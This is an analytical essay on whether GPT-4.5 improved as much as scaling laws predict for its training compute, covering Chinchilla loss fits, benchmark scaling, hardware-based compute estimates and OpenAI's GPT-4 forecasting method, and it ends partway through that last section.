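# Did GPT-4.5 Improve as Much as Scaling Laws Predicted for Its Training Compute?

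## What a tenfold increase in compute should buy

GPT-4.5 is a large language model that OpenAI released on 27 February 2025. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), called it the company's largest model and credited its gains to more compute and data, along with some changes to architecture and optimization. OpenAI had already trained other models, such as o1 and o3-mini, to write out a long chain of thought before answering, but it did not train GPT-4.5 to do this. GPT-4.5 answers straight away, as GPT-4 did in March 2023. By most outside estimates, OpenAI used roughly ten times as much compute to train GPT-4.5 as it did to train GPT-4, and many people who tried the new model found the improvement disappointing. Others replied that the critics expected too much. They argued that a tenfold increase in compute should produce only half the improvement seen from GPT-3 to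 GPT-4, and that GPT-4.5 improved by about that much.

Judging between them requires comparing the observed gain with an expected one. People have derived expected gains from formulas for a model's prediction error and from OpenAI's version numbers, but neither translates directly into a benchmark score.

### Scaling laws for loss

Developers first pretrain a language model on a huge collection of text. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. Post-training then uses examples, human preferences or rewards to shape how the model answers. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the final training run, counted in FLOP and usually written as a power of ten.

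Researchers usually measure pretraining by test loss, the model's average error when predicting the next token in text it did not train on. The error on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a loss of 1.8 corresponds to a typical probability of about one in six. Loss falls along a smooth curve as compute grows, and a scaling law is a formula fitted to that curve.

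The best-known one comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

People call it the Chinchilla formula, after the 70-billion-parameter model the team built to test its conclusions. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable, so no amount of compute can remove it. The other two terms make up the reducible loss. One shrinks as the model gets bigger, and the other shrinks as it trains on more text.

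Compute is roughly 6ND, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade size against data. Minimizing L under that constraint makes N grow as compute to the power β/(α+β) and D as compute to the power α/(α+β). Put those back into the formula and both reducible terms turn out to shrink at the same rate:

$$L - E \propto C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

With the paper's α of 0.339 and β of 0.285, the exponent is −0.155. Since 10^−0.155 is 0.70, ten times the compute removes about 30% of the reducible loss, and another tenfold increase removes the same share of what is left.

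In *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication from the research group Epoch AI, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) got different values for those exponents when they refitted the formula to 240 data points recovered from one of the original figures. The DeepMind team confirmed that the main reason was that its optimizer had stopped before reaching the best fit. At Chinchilla's scale, the original fit also implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the refit implies about 20, the ratio DeepMind used to train Chinchilla.

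| | Original fit, 2022 | Refit, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| E (irreducible loss) | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Exponent on compute | −0.155 | −0.178 |
| Reducible loss that tenfold compute removes | 30% | 34% |
| Total loss at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.822 | 1.900 |
| Total loss at 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.784 | 1.872 |

The last two rows apply each fit to 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the estimate for GPT-4 in Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, and then to ten times that. A drop in loss from 1.82 to 1.78 is only about 2% of the total but 30% of the reducible loss, because more than nine tenths of the loss at this scale is irreducible. Quoting only one of these percentages can make GPT-4.5 look like a success or a failure.

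The values in the table are only rough illustrations. OpenAI does not publish its test losses, and its data and architecture differ from DeepMind's. The table also extrapolates far beyond DeepMind's largest fixed-budget experiments, which used 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. GPT-4 probably used about 7,000 times as much. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the *Chinchilla* formula's predictions got worse as the compute gap widened between the runs used for fitting and the runs to be forecast.

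OpenAI may also have lacked the text to scale data in step with model size. In a talk about the training run that Glenn Lockwood partly transcribed, one OpenAI speaker described the company as much more "data bound" from GPT-4.5 onward, at least for some kinds of data. But even if OpenAI had started from the best split at GPT-4's scale and put the whole tenfold increase into a bigger model, with no added text, the reducible loss would still fall by about 25% on the original fit, compared with 30% for the ideal split. A shortage of data would therefore reduce the expected gain but not eliminate it, as long as the formula holds at that scale.

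### From loss to test scores

The public evidence about GPT-4.5 consists of scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and test loss predicts those scores much less reliably than compute predicts test loss. Test loss is an average over every token in a body of text, and most of those tokens are easy or irrelevant to any given benchmark. Benchmarks also usually count each answer as either right or wrong.

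Scores also have limits at both ends. A model that guesses on four-choice questions gets 25%, and no model can beat 100%, or even reach it if some of the official answers are wrong. Between the floor and the ceiling accuracy tends to follow an S-shaped curve as compute grows. *Universal scaling law* (2026) handles this by converting accuracy into

$$\ell = \ln\frac{\text{acc} - a}{1 - \text{acc}}$$

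where *a* is the floor, and fitting a power law to the result. The conversion makes it easy to see how much the starting point matters. Imagine a four-choice test on which ten times the compute raises ℓ by exactly one unit. A model that starts at 62.5%, halfway between guessing and perfection, gains about 17 points. Start it at 29% and it gains fewer than 6. At 96% there is room for a little over 2. The compute was the same each time, so a gain of two points can be a disappointment or precisely on schedule.

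Two papers from 2025 seem to disagree about how well anyone can forecast such scores. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) plotted performance against pretraining loss for 46 tasks from an earlier study. Only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. On the rest, scores jumped suddenly, fluctuated, showed no trend, or got worse as loss fell. The paper also found that a change in setup could change the shape of the curve for the same task.

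Five months later, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues reported in an Apple paper, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), that accuracy is predictable after all. They related accuracy directly to compute, without using loss as an intermediate step. Their formula is −log Q = A/C^α, where Q is accuracy after subtracting the contribution of guessing. They fitted it on runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, then forecast accuracy on twelve benchmarks for models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The forecasts missed by an average of 2 percentage points overall and 5.6 points on the worst benchmark, a set of grade-school math problems called GSM8K.

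Some of this disagreement is about definitions. Lourie and colleagues looked for a straight line after a simple transformation and classed S-shaped improvement as "breakthrough" scaling, one of their irregular categories. Krajewski and colleagues chose a formula that can bend into an S. The larger difference is how tightly the experiments were controlled. One team at Apple trained every model with the same architecture and data mixture, which seems to be what makes forecasting work. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of this literature, cites evidence that pretraining loss tracks capability across changes of scale and architecture if the pretraining data stays fixed. OpenAI could run such a controlled comparison on its own models, but outsiders comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4 can't because they don't know what data either model was trained on.

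Outsiders can fit a line or curve to benchmark scores across many models from many developers, using estimated compute. Such a compute trend is looser than a scaling law for loss, because the models differ in much besides compute. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, did this with thousands of post-trained models whose weights are public. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at a given pretraining compute, and found that an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of compute described it well. On four benchmarks, the share of newer models scoring at or below the curve fitted to older ones was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. The older curve did not hold on hard mathematics, because attainable scores at the same compute kept rising as methods improved.

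They also compared models before and after post-training. On MMLU-Pro, a knowledge-heavy test, models fresh from pretraining already scored close to the best attainable score. On hard mathematics and instruction following, they scored far below it. A knowledge test should therefore come closest to showing what GPT-4.5 gained from its extra pretraining, while a jump in mathematics over a model from 2023 could owe as much to two years of better post-training. This pattern may not hold at GPT-4.5's scale, because the paper's headline estimates are for 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of GPT-4's compute.

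### The half-generation argument

The defense of GPT-4.5 that most people heard in February 2025 involved no curves. It used the version number, and it goes like this:

1. Each whole GPT number has stood for about a hundredfold rise in training compute.
2. Two successive tenfold rises make a hundredfold rise, so a tenfold rise is half a generation.
3. GPT-4.5 had about ten times the training compute of GPT-4.
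4. It should therefore improve on GPT-4 by about half as much as GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.

The hundredfold convention is OpenAI's own. In the talk that Lockwood transcribed, a speaker confirmed that the company used it for each major version number, and an outside analysis, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), describes the same pattern. On launch day, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had since left, gave the popular version, in which each 0.5 in the version number means roughly ten times the pretraining compute. In the same notes, quoted in Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (2025), he wrote that GPT-4.5 had "10X more pretraining compute than GPT4".

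The actual steps were less regular than the rule suggests.

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Rise since the last whole number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2–4 × 10²¹ | |
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 75 to 150 times |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 2.5 × 10²⁴, if halfway | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 70 times (range 27 to 147) |

The lower figure for GPT-2 follows from Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, which puts the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4 at 10,000-fold. The figure for GPT-3 comes from the blogger tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*. OpenAI gave no figure for GPT-3.5, so the table uses the midpoint between its neighbors on a logarithmic scale. That midpoint isn't evidence that GPT-3.5 was a half generation.

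GPT-4's compute is also an estimate. tmychow gets about 2 × 10²⁵ from unconfirmed reports of the model's size and training data, and about the same from reports that OpenAI ran 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for three months. The same post also multiplies GPT-3's compute by a hundred as a check, but this assumes the convention and so cannot support it. *Compute-intensive models*, a table in Epoch AI's database, gives a 90% interval of 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵, and the range in the last row comes from that interval.

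None of this weakens the argument much, because "half" is still a fair description of the compute. If the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was seventyfold, a tenfold increase covers 54% of it, measured in orders of magnitude. The share is 70% at the low end of the interval and 46% at the high end.

The argument that half the orders of magnitude should bring half the gain rests on an unstated assumption that capability is linear in the logarithm of compute. Loss departs slightly from that pattern. On the original Chinchilla fit, a hundredfold increase in compute removes 51% of the reducible loss, with 30 of those percentage points coming from the first tenfold increase and 21 from the second. Benchmark scores depart from it much more. When they follow an S-shaped curve, nearly all of the gain from a hundredfold increase can come from just one of the two tenfold increases, and which one depends on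 the test.

GPT-4 also benefited from improvements other than compute. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* attributes about two-thirds of a decade's progress in language models to scale. Applying that average to the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is rough, but it suggests that a tenfold increase in compute alone should produce about a third of that step. A forecast of half would be too high unless methods also kept improving.

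OpenAI also chooses its version numbers, and they may not track training compute. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably also an attempt at a model called GPT-5, and notes that the GPT-5 released in August 2025 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. The half-generation argument is a good reason not to have expected a leap as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but it can't be used to predict how many points GPT-4.5 should have gained on any particular exam.

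### Effective compute and the two baselines

Methods also kept improving, and researchers account for this with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better methods since a reference date. If new techniques let a developer reach the same performance with a quarter of the operations, the same amount of training compute counts as four times as much effective compute.

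The Decoder reports that Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, said the name GPT-4.5 reflects the improvement expected from an order of magnitude more computing power combined with efficiency gains. That should be a larger improvement than a tenfold rise in raw compute would bring alone. If efficiency grows fourfold a year, as tmychow assumes, it would have risen about 15-fold in the nearly two years between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. Combined with the tenfold rise in compute, that gives a total increase of roughly 150-fold.

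The 150-fold rise in effective compute should be compared with GPT-4's rise on the same measure. Applying the same yearly rate to the 33 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4 turns that seventyfold step into one of about 3,000-fold. Measured in orders of magnitude, GPT-4.5's step is then a little over 60% as large, so the half-generation estimate holds up reasonably well. Using effective compute for GPT-4.5 alone would wrongly make its step look like more than a full generation. The yearly rate is a guess, and GPT-4.5 may not have benefited from the full two years of progress. Its training data stopped in October 2023, as Willison pointed out, so OpenAI may have settled parts of the recipe well before the release.

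The last choice is the baseline, the earlier model against which to measure the gain. One candidate is the original GPT-4 of March 2023, the natural choice for the half-generation argument because the tenfold figure is relative to it. But any gain over it also reflects two years of better data and post-training, so the comparison overstates the effect of extra compute.

The other is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024 and used as the main comparison when it launched GPT-4.5. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) describes the new model as "building on GPT-4o" and says that the two had similar supervision and human-feedback training. A comparison with GPT-4o therefore excludes many of the improvements in method made after GPT-4 and comes closer to measuring the effect of scale alone. It also shows a smaller gain. By tmychow's account, GPT-4o matched or beat GPT-4 at a fraction of its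 size, so OpenAI's users already had some of the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 before the new model was released.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much compute separates GPT-4o from GPT-4.5. Epoch AI lists GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but it inferred that figure from the model's benchmark scores, using a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If the figure is right and GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4, then compute rose about 5.5-fold from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5. On the original Chinchilla fit, that increase removes 23% of the reducible loss, compared with 30% for a tenfold increase. But GPT-4o's compute estimate is high because its scores are high, so the estimate can't be used to test whether scores rose as much as the added compute predicts.

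"GPT-4o" also refers to more than one model, because OpenAI kept updating it. The system card's test of factual questions about people used the latest public version, which may not have been the one from May 2024.

Reasoning models such as o1 also make a poor baseline, because OpenAI improved them mainly through post-training. Epoch AI estimates, from limited data, that the new techniques let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. On tasks that reward long reasoning, o1 could therefore match a model with ten times its pretraining compute, which is the entire compute advantage GPT-4.5 had over GPT-4.

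## How much compute GPT-4.5 used

OpenAI has never published a training compute figure for GPT-4.5. At launch it also withheld the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods, according to the newsletter article *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big*. Outside estimates differ by nearly a factor of ten, from 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to about 6 × 10²⁶. The low estimate is three times GPT-4's compute, an increase that should have been expected to bring only a modest improvement. If GPT-4.5 instead used the high estimate, almost thirty times GPT-4's compute, an improvement of half a generation would be small for the increase.

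### GPT-4

Those multiples depend on the estimate of GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of AI models, describes two ways to estimate a model's compute when the developer doesn't report it.

One is to count the arithmetic. Running a token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many again, so training costs roughly six operations per parameter per token. GPT-4 is reportedly a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token through only some of the network, so only the active parameters count. tmychow cites reports of 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion training tokens:

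$$6 \times (2.8 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.3 \times 10^{13}) \approx 2.2 \times 10^{25}$$

The other way is to count what the chips could have done. Multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, by their peak speed, and by their utilization, the fraction of peak speed they actually achieved. Chips in a big training run spend much of their time waiting for memory or for each other, and Epoch AI gives 30–50% as the typical range. For GPT-4, tmychow uses 25,000 A100 chips, 90 days and 33% utilization. An A100 can do 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so:

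$$25{,}000 \times (90 \times 86{,}400) \times (3.12 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.33 \approx 2.0 \times 10^{25}$$

The run may have been slightly longer. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data, analyzed by the research firm SemiAnalysis, that put it at 90 to 100 days. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) gives the same duration. A 95-day run would have used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is also Epoch AI's figure.

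The reports behind the two calculations may all go back to one leak, so the matching results may not be independent confirmation. Anyone who had the model's size, data, chips and duration could also have picked the utilization that made the two answers match. The inputs vary between accounts, too. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, puts GPT-4's active parameters at about 200 billion, which would lower the first result to 1.6 × 10²⁵.

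In its documentation, Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as its example of a "speculative" compute estimate, a grade that nominally allows for the true value to be 31 times higher or lower. The interval it gives for GPT-4 is much narrower, and its central estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP is still the best available.

### Chips and days

The best evidence about GPT-4.5's training compute comes from Epoch AI's analysis of how OpenAI divided its cloud computing budget in 2024, which included an estimate of what the model's final training run cost. Epoch based that estimate on the size of the cluster and the length of the run, because it had more evidence about those than about FLOP. It estimated that the cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and that the run lasted 90 to 165 days, where each range spans the 10th to 90th percentiles.

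The cluster estimate is based on satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Goodyear, Arizona, and a third party's estimate. Epoch AI thought the run had probably begun in May and ended in September. May 1 through September 30 is 153 days, so the upper figure of 165 days allows for some error in the dates.

Epoch AI stopped at the cost, and the conversion to FLOP below is not its own. An H100 can do about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 16-bit precision, meaning that it uses 16 bits to store each number. At 40% utilization, the low ends of both ranges give

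$$40{,}000 \times (90 \times 86{,}400) \times (9.89 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.4 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{26}$$

and the high ends give 5.6 × 10²⁶.

| H100 chips | Days | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 90 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 6 |
| 63,000 | 122 | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 13 |
| 100,000 | 90 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 15 |
| 100,000 | 165 | 5.6 × 10²⁶ | 27 |

The second row uses the geometric midpoint of each range. The first and last rows are unlikely extremes, because they require cluster size and training duration to be both near the low end or both near the high end. If cluster size and duration are independent and roughly lognormal, the 10th-to-90th-percentile range for compute is about 1.5 × 10²⁶ to 4.6 × 10²⁶, or 7 to 22 times GPT-4's.

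However, this arithmetic assumes 40% utilization, and the actual figure is unknown. At 30%, the first row drops to about 4 times GPT-4, and at 50%, the last row rises to 34 times. There are reasons to suspect that OpenAI fell short of 40%. Amin Tootoonchian, its chief system architect, said in the company's talk about the run that no single cluster had enough compute and that OpenAI "had to go to multicluster training". Spreading one run over several clusters usually reduces efficiency somewhat. *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood's notes on the talk, also includes a speaker's recollection that the projected finish was at one point about two years away, before the team fixed a few problems and got a large speedup. A slow start would pull the run's average utilization below its final level.

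But the same remark about clusters could raise the estimate, because if OpenAI used more than one cluster, it may have used chips beyond those at Goodyear.

The estimate also depends on numerical precision. H100s can do 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit, and OpenAI mentioned low-precision training in its launch video. If the whole run had used 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilization, the third row of the table would double to about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is an upper limit for the 90-day case, because developers usually keep some of the work at higher precision. Epoch AI's database doesn't adjust for number format, so it would count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. GPT-4 would not have had the same speedup, because A100s have no 8-bit floating-point mode.

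Training cost gives a rough check on the compute estimate. In September 2025, Epoch AI used $200 million as an illustrative figure for GPT-4.5's pretraining. In a footnote, it guessed that training had cost slightly less than the roughly $500 million spent on xAI's Grok 4. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, $200 million buys 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million buys 3.6 × 10²⁶. Both results fall within the hardware range, which is to be expected if Epoch AI based its cost and hardware estimates on much the same evidence.

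All of these figures cover only the final run, not the several very large "de-risking" runs that OpenAI's speakers said came before it. Whether the figures include post-training makes little difference, since until recently most language models got about a hundred times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training, according to Epoch AI.

### Size and price

The 6ND formula would give GPT-4.5's training compute if its parameter count and training token count were known. Outsiders have guessed at both, but their guesses are less independent than they appear.

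The most explicit estimate is Lambert's, in Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* (2025). He suggests that GPT-4.5 has five times as many parameters as GPT-4 and was trained on twice as much data, which would take ten times the compute. He puts the total at 5 to 7 trillion parameters, with about 600 billion active for each token if GPT-4.5 uses the same share of its network as GPT-4 did. He warns that his estimates aren't based on leaked information and have big error bars.

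Lambert's estimate isn't evidence for a tenfold increase, because he starts from existing estimates of "about an order of magnitude" and looks for a size that fits. His numbers also aren't quite consistent, since tripling active parameters from 200 billion to 600 billion and doubling the data gives six times the compute rather than ten. Using tmychow's inputs for GPT-4 instead, 600 billion active parameters and 26 trillion tokens come to 9.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only 4.5 times the GPT-4 estimate. To reach ten times the compute with double the data, GPT-4.5 would need five times as many *active* parameters, or between 1 and 1.4 trillion.

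Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, reports lower outside guesses of 4 or 5 trillion total parameters, versus up to 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. If the share of active parameters stayed the same, the model grew by a factor of 2.2 to 2.8, and a tenfold rise in compute would have required roughly four times as much text, about 50 trillion tokens. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of itself as increasingly short of data.

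OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, which is 2.5 times the $30 and $60 it charged for the standard version of GPT-4 at launch. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so if OpenAI had the same profit margin and hardware cost per operation for both models, GPT-4.5 would have 2.5 times as many active parameters as GPT-4.

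Hardware costs were not equal, however. Transformer quotes Josh You of Epoch AI as saying that an H100 is about three times as good as an A100. If an hour on either chip cost OpenAI the same, the price would be consistent with a model with up to 7.5 times GPT-4's active parameters. An H100-hour costs more than an A100-hour, so the actual limit is lower. Depending on whether OpenAI also doubled the data, the prices are consistent with 2.5 to 15 times GPT-4's training compute, without allowing for a change in profit margin.

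GPT-4.5 cost 30 times as much as GPT-4o for input and 15 times as much for output, yet the two models have the same knowledge cutoff. A developer can make a model cheaper to run by making it smaller than the compute-optimal size and training it on more text. Suppose OpenAI used 10²⁶ FLOP to train GPT-4o this way, with ten times the optimal number of tokens per parameter, and then used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train GPT-4.5 with the optimal number. GPT-4.5 would then have about five and a half times GPT-4o's active parameters and only about half its training text. OpenAI could have reused text it already had, which would explain the unchanged cutoff.

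The numbers don't establish how much compute GPT-4.5 used. This explanation implies a price gap of five or six times, well below the actual gap, so higher margins, low demand or an even smaller GPT-4o would have to explain the rest. It also requires GPT-4o to have used 10²⁶ FLOP, twice the upper end of Epoch AI's range for that model.

### Where "ten times" came from

By the end of launch day people were repeating the tenfold figure as fact, most of them without separate evidence. Karpathy, whose notes Willison quoted, may have been applying the rule about version numbers. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* more cautiously wrote "possibly 10x more", but based this on a general remark by OpenAI about what each new order of magnitude of compute brings. tmychow treats the figure as known and gives no source.

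Tootoonchian's remark is better evidence because he worked on the run. He described the move to several clusters as part of "aiming for another 10x jump". That was a goal, and he didn't specify whether the 10x referred to raw operations alone or included efficiency gains. But OpenAI could plausibly have reached it in raw operations. Using ten times GPT-4's compute over the same training time would take about 83,000 H100s, if each were three times as fast as the chips used for GPT-4. That number is within Epoch AI's range for the cluster.

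There was also a written statement, which OpenAI withdrew. The original system card that OpenAI released on launch day described GPT-4.5 as its largest language model, "improving on GPT-4’s computational efficiency by more than 10x". OpenAI didn't explain the phrase, and it could mean several quite different things:

- *GPT-4.5 is ten times cheaper to run than GPT-4.* This is hard to believe of a much larger model that cost 2.5 times as much to use.
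- *OpenAI's training methods had become ten times as efficient.* That would be an ordinary rate of progress. At tmychow's rate of fourfold a year, a tenfold gain takes 20 months, and the two releases were 23 months apart. Ten times the raw compute would then mean a hundredfold rise in effective compute.
- *Effective compute rose tenfold in total.* Better methods might then account for most of the gain, and raw compute might have risen only two or three times. The hardware evidence counts against this, since even 40,000 H100s for 90 days would come to six times GPT-4's compute.
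- *Someone meant "compute" and wrote "computational efficiency".* The claim follows directly on the one about the model's size, and ten is the number OpenAI's own staff used for the jump.

The last reading seems the most likely, and the second almost as likely. Both fit about ten times the raw compute, but they imply very different amounts of effective compute, so we can't tell from the phrase alone what GPT-4.5 should have achieved.

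The same sentence began by saying that GPT-4.5 "is not a frontier model". Kahn reports that OpenAI deleted that line within hours, for unclear reasons. In *On GPT-4.5*, Mowshowitz (2025) relays the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that this was an odd label for the largest model OpenAI had trained. Mowshowitz adds that the label mattered because OpenAI had made safety commitments that applied only to frontier models. That dispute is enough to explain the deletion, and OpenAI may have removed the words about efficiency only because they were in the same sentence, so their removal is not a sign that the "10x" was wrong.

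### The estimate of 6.4 × 10²⁵

Epoch AI's table of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵, which is far below the other published figures and only three times GPT-4's compute. If that figure is correct, scaling laws would predict only a small improvement. On the original Chinchilla fit, tripling compute removes about 16% of the reducible loss, roughly half of what a tenfold increase removes.

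The table has a column for the reasoning behind each entry, and GPT-4.5's cell is blank. It is in a run of blank cells, including those for GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, below Gemini 1.5 Pro's cell, which reads "Compute imputed from benchmark scores". That explanation almost certainly applies to the whole group, which would make GPT-4.5's figure benchmark-imputed compute, a guess at how much compute a model used, worked backwards from how well it scored.

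To make such a guess, Epoch AI collects benchmark scores for models whose compute it knows and fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark. It then finds the compute at which each curve reaches the score of the model whose compute is unknown, and takes the median across all available benchmarks. Because training methods improve over time, for these estimates it used only reference models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family from 2024.

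Epoch AI tested the method on models whose training compute it already knew, by hiding those figures and estimating them. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 times the true figure. For the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3, it was 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, against a true figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵.

An error of 2.2 times would put GPT-4.5 between 2.9 × 10²⁵ and 1.4 × 10²⁶, and an error of five times would raise the upper end to 3.2 × 10²⁶, so the imputed figure doesn't really contradict the hardware estimates. The error is also probably larger than average for this model, because the estimate lies beyond the largest model in the published test and S-shaped curves flatten near the top, where a point or two on a benchmark can correspond to a large difference in compute.

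When the two kinds of evidence disagree, the hardware evidence should carry more weight. At 40% utilization, 40,000 H100s would reach 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 47 days, about half the shortest run that Epoch AI considered likely. The table also contradicts itself. Its note on Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, groups GPT-4.5 with xAI's Grok-3 as "next-generation" in scale, but it lists Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, seven times its figure for GPT-4.5.

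The more basic problem is that the imputed figure is circular. It is the amount of compute a model on the trend would need to get GPT-4.5's scores, so GPT-4.5 will fall on or near the trend however good or bad it is. In its documentation, Epoch AI warns researchers to exclude such estimates from any analysis of how benchmark scores relate to compute.

The figure is useful here only for comparison with an estimate that doesn't depend on benchmark scores. If GPT-4.5 used about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it performed on the benchmarks Epoch AI chose like a model trained with a third as much compute. This suggests underperformance, but only weakly, because a threefold gap is within the method's normal error.

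### GPT-4o

Epoch AI's estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4o, the other baseline, has the same defect. Both models' figures are imputed from benchmark scores, so the implied ratio of GPT-4.5's compute to GPT-4o's, only 1.7, is just the difference in their scores converted into compute.

Epoch AI's analysis of OpenAI's spending instead used a range of 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Reports about GPT-4o's size suggest that the lower part of this range is more likely. Lambert mentions rumors of as few as 60 billion active parameters, and tmychow describes models from that period as four to eight times smaller than their predecessors. Training a model with 60 billion active parameters would take 28 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, about twice as many as GPT-4 was reportedly trained on. Reaching 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take more than 100 trillion tokens.

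The geometric midpoint of Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o is 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost the same as GPT-4's training compute. GPT-4.5 may therefore have used about ten times as much compute as either model, and the 5.5-fold increase calculated from GPT-4o's imputed compute is probably too low. If GPT-4.5 used 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the full range for GPT-4o implies an increase of between 4 and 21 times.

### A working range

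The best estimate is that GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4 (2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP), with a range of 6 to 27 times (1.2 × 10²⁶ to 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP). The range comes from the hardware evidence. Its midpoint is closer to 13 times, but ten is well within the error and matches OpenAI's target. GPT-4's compute is also uncertain. If GPT-4 used 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the top of Epoch AI's interval, then GPT-4.5 used between 3 and 13 times as much.

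The expected gain varies a good deal across the range. On the original Chinchilla fit, GPT-4.5's reducible loss should be 24% lower than GPT-4's at the low end, 30% lower at ten times GPT-4's compute, and 40% lower at the high end. If one generation is the seventyfold increase in compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4, then on a log scale the low end is about 40% of a generation and the high end is almost 80%. A gain that looks like half a generation would therefore be slightly better than expected if OpenAI used 40,000 chips for three months, but clearly disappointing if it used 100,000 chips for more than five months.

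## OpenAI's own forecast

Unlike outsiders, OpenAI knows how much compute it used for each earlier model and what loss each one reached, so it could project GPT-4.5's loss and then check the result. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said on release day that GPT-4.5 had matched OpenAI's projection. The company has published neither the projection nor the result, so outsiders have to judge the claim from its published forecast for GPT-4 and from what its staff have told interviewers and reporters.

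### The precedent of GPT-4

To forecast the loss of a large run, a laboratory trains a series of small models with the recipe it plans to use for the big one. It plots their final losses against compute, fits a curve, and extends the curve to the planned compute budget. The forecast also helps engineers detect faults during training. Nobody can afford to train a model this size several times to find the best settings, so engineers look for a fault if the loss goes above the forecast.

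OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two such forecasts. The first was of loss, using the formula

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

where C is training compute, b is negative, and c is the irreducible loss. This is a scaling law with model size and data folded into one variable. The small models behind the fit used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the main run started, without using partial results, and reported that it matched the final loss "with high accuracy".

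The second forecast was for HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. OpenAI found that its models roughly followed

$$-\mathbb{E}_P[\log(\text{pass rate}(C))] = \alpha C^{-k}$$

The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed, and the average is over a set of problems P. As compute grows, the right side shrinks toward zero and pass rates approach 100%. With enough attempts, this measure can detect an improvement from one success in a thousand to one in a hundred, which a test with a single attempt per problem would usually miss.

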